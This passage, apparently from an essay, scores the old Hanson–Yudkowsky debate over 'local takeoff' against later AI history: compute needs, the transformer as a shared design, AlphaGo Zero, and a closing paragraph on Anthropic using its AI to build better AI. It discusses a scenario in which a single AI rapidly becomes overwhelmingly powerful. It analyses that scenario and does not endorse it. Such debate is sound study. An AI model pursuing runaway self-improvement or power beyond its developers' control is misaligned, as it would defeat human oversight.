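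Yudkowsky was badly wrong about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. That might yet prove possible, and Byrnes still expects something similar, but the guess failed as a guide to how AI would develop. So did the scenario of a small team building AI with a computer in a basement. Hanson thought AI advanced mostly when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. That describes 2012 well, when a neural network running on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest and started the current boom.

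Hanson also predicted more accurately how AI systems would share improvements. Yudkowsky saw many incompatible designs at AI conferences and expected improvements to stay with the system that made them. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin with a confusing variety of designs and then settle on a standard. Most leading AI models now use one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help programs that handle text, speech or images.

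Whether AIs can share learned knowledge is harder to judge. Engineers can combine some models by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally requires the models to share a starting point, and companies still train many new models from scratch. Yudkowsky's prediction that even AIs of the same design would form their concepts in mutually unintelligible ways was too strong, but it had some basis.

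The evidence about human knowledge partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson thought that accumulated human knowledge would matter more than a clever design, and language models do depend on enormous amounts of human writing. But in 2017 AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human at Go without studying a single human game. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that an AI can quickly do without centuries of human learning. Go is an easy case, since the rules are simple and a program can play itself millions of times. DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game *StarCraft II* needed human games to get started.

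They also disagreed about whether progress would come from a few deep insights or thousands of small ones. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either side. The transformer is a simple idea with huge consequences, but companies needed many small improvements and vastly more computing power to turn it into today's models.

Overall, Hanson's record is somewhat better on the points relevant to a local takeoff. His main bet, against a single hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful, has not been settled. Taken literally, it may never be, because companies now train their AIs instead of coding them by hand.

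The newest evidence supports Yudkowsky on a different point. Anthropic now resembles UberTool, Hanson's imaginary firm whose tools improve one another, more than Engelbart's laboratory did. It uses its AI to build better AI, which METR estimates gets it most of the way to doubling its pace of development, and it keeps its best models to itself for a time. But it still buys its chips from other firms, and at least one rival has kept up with it.
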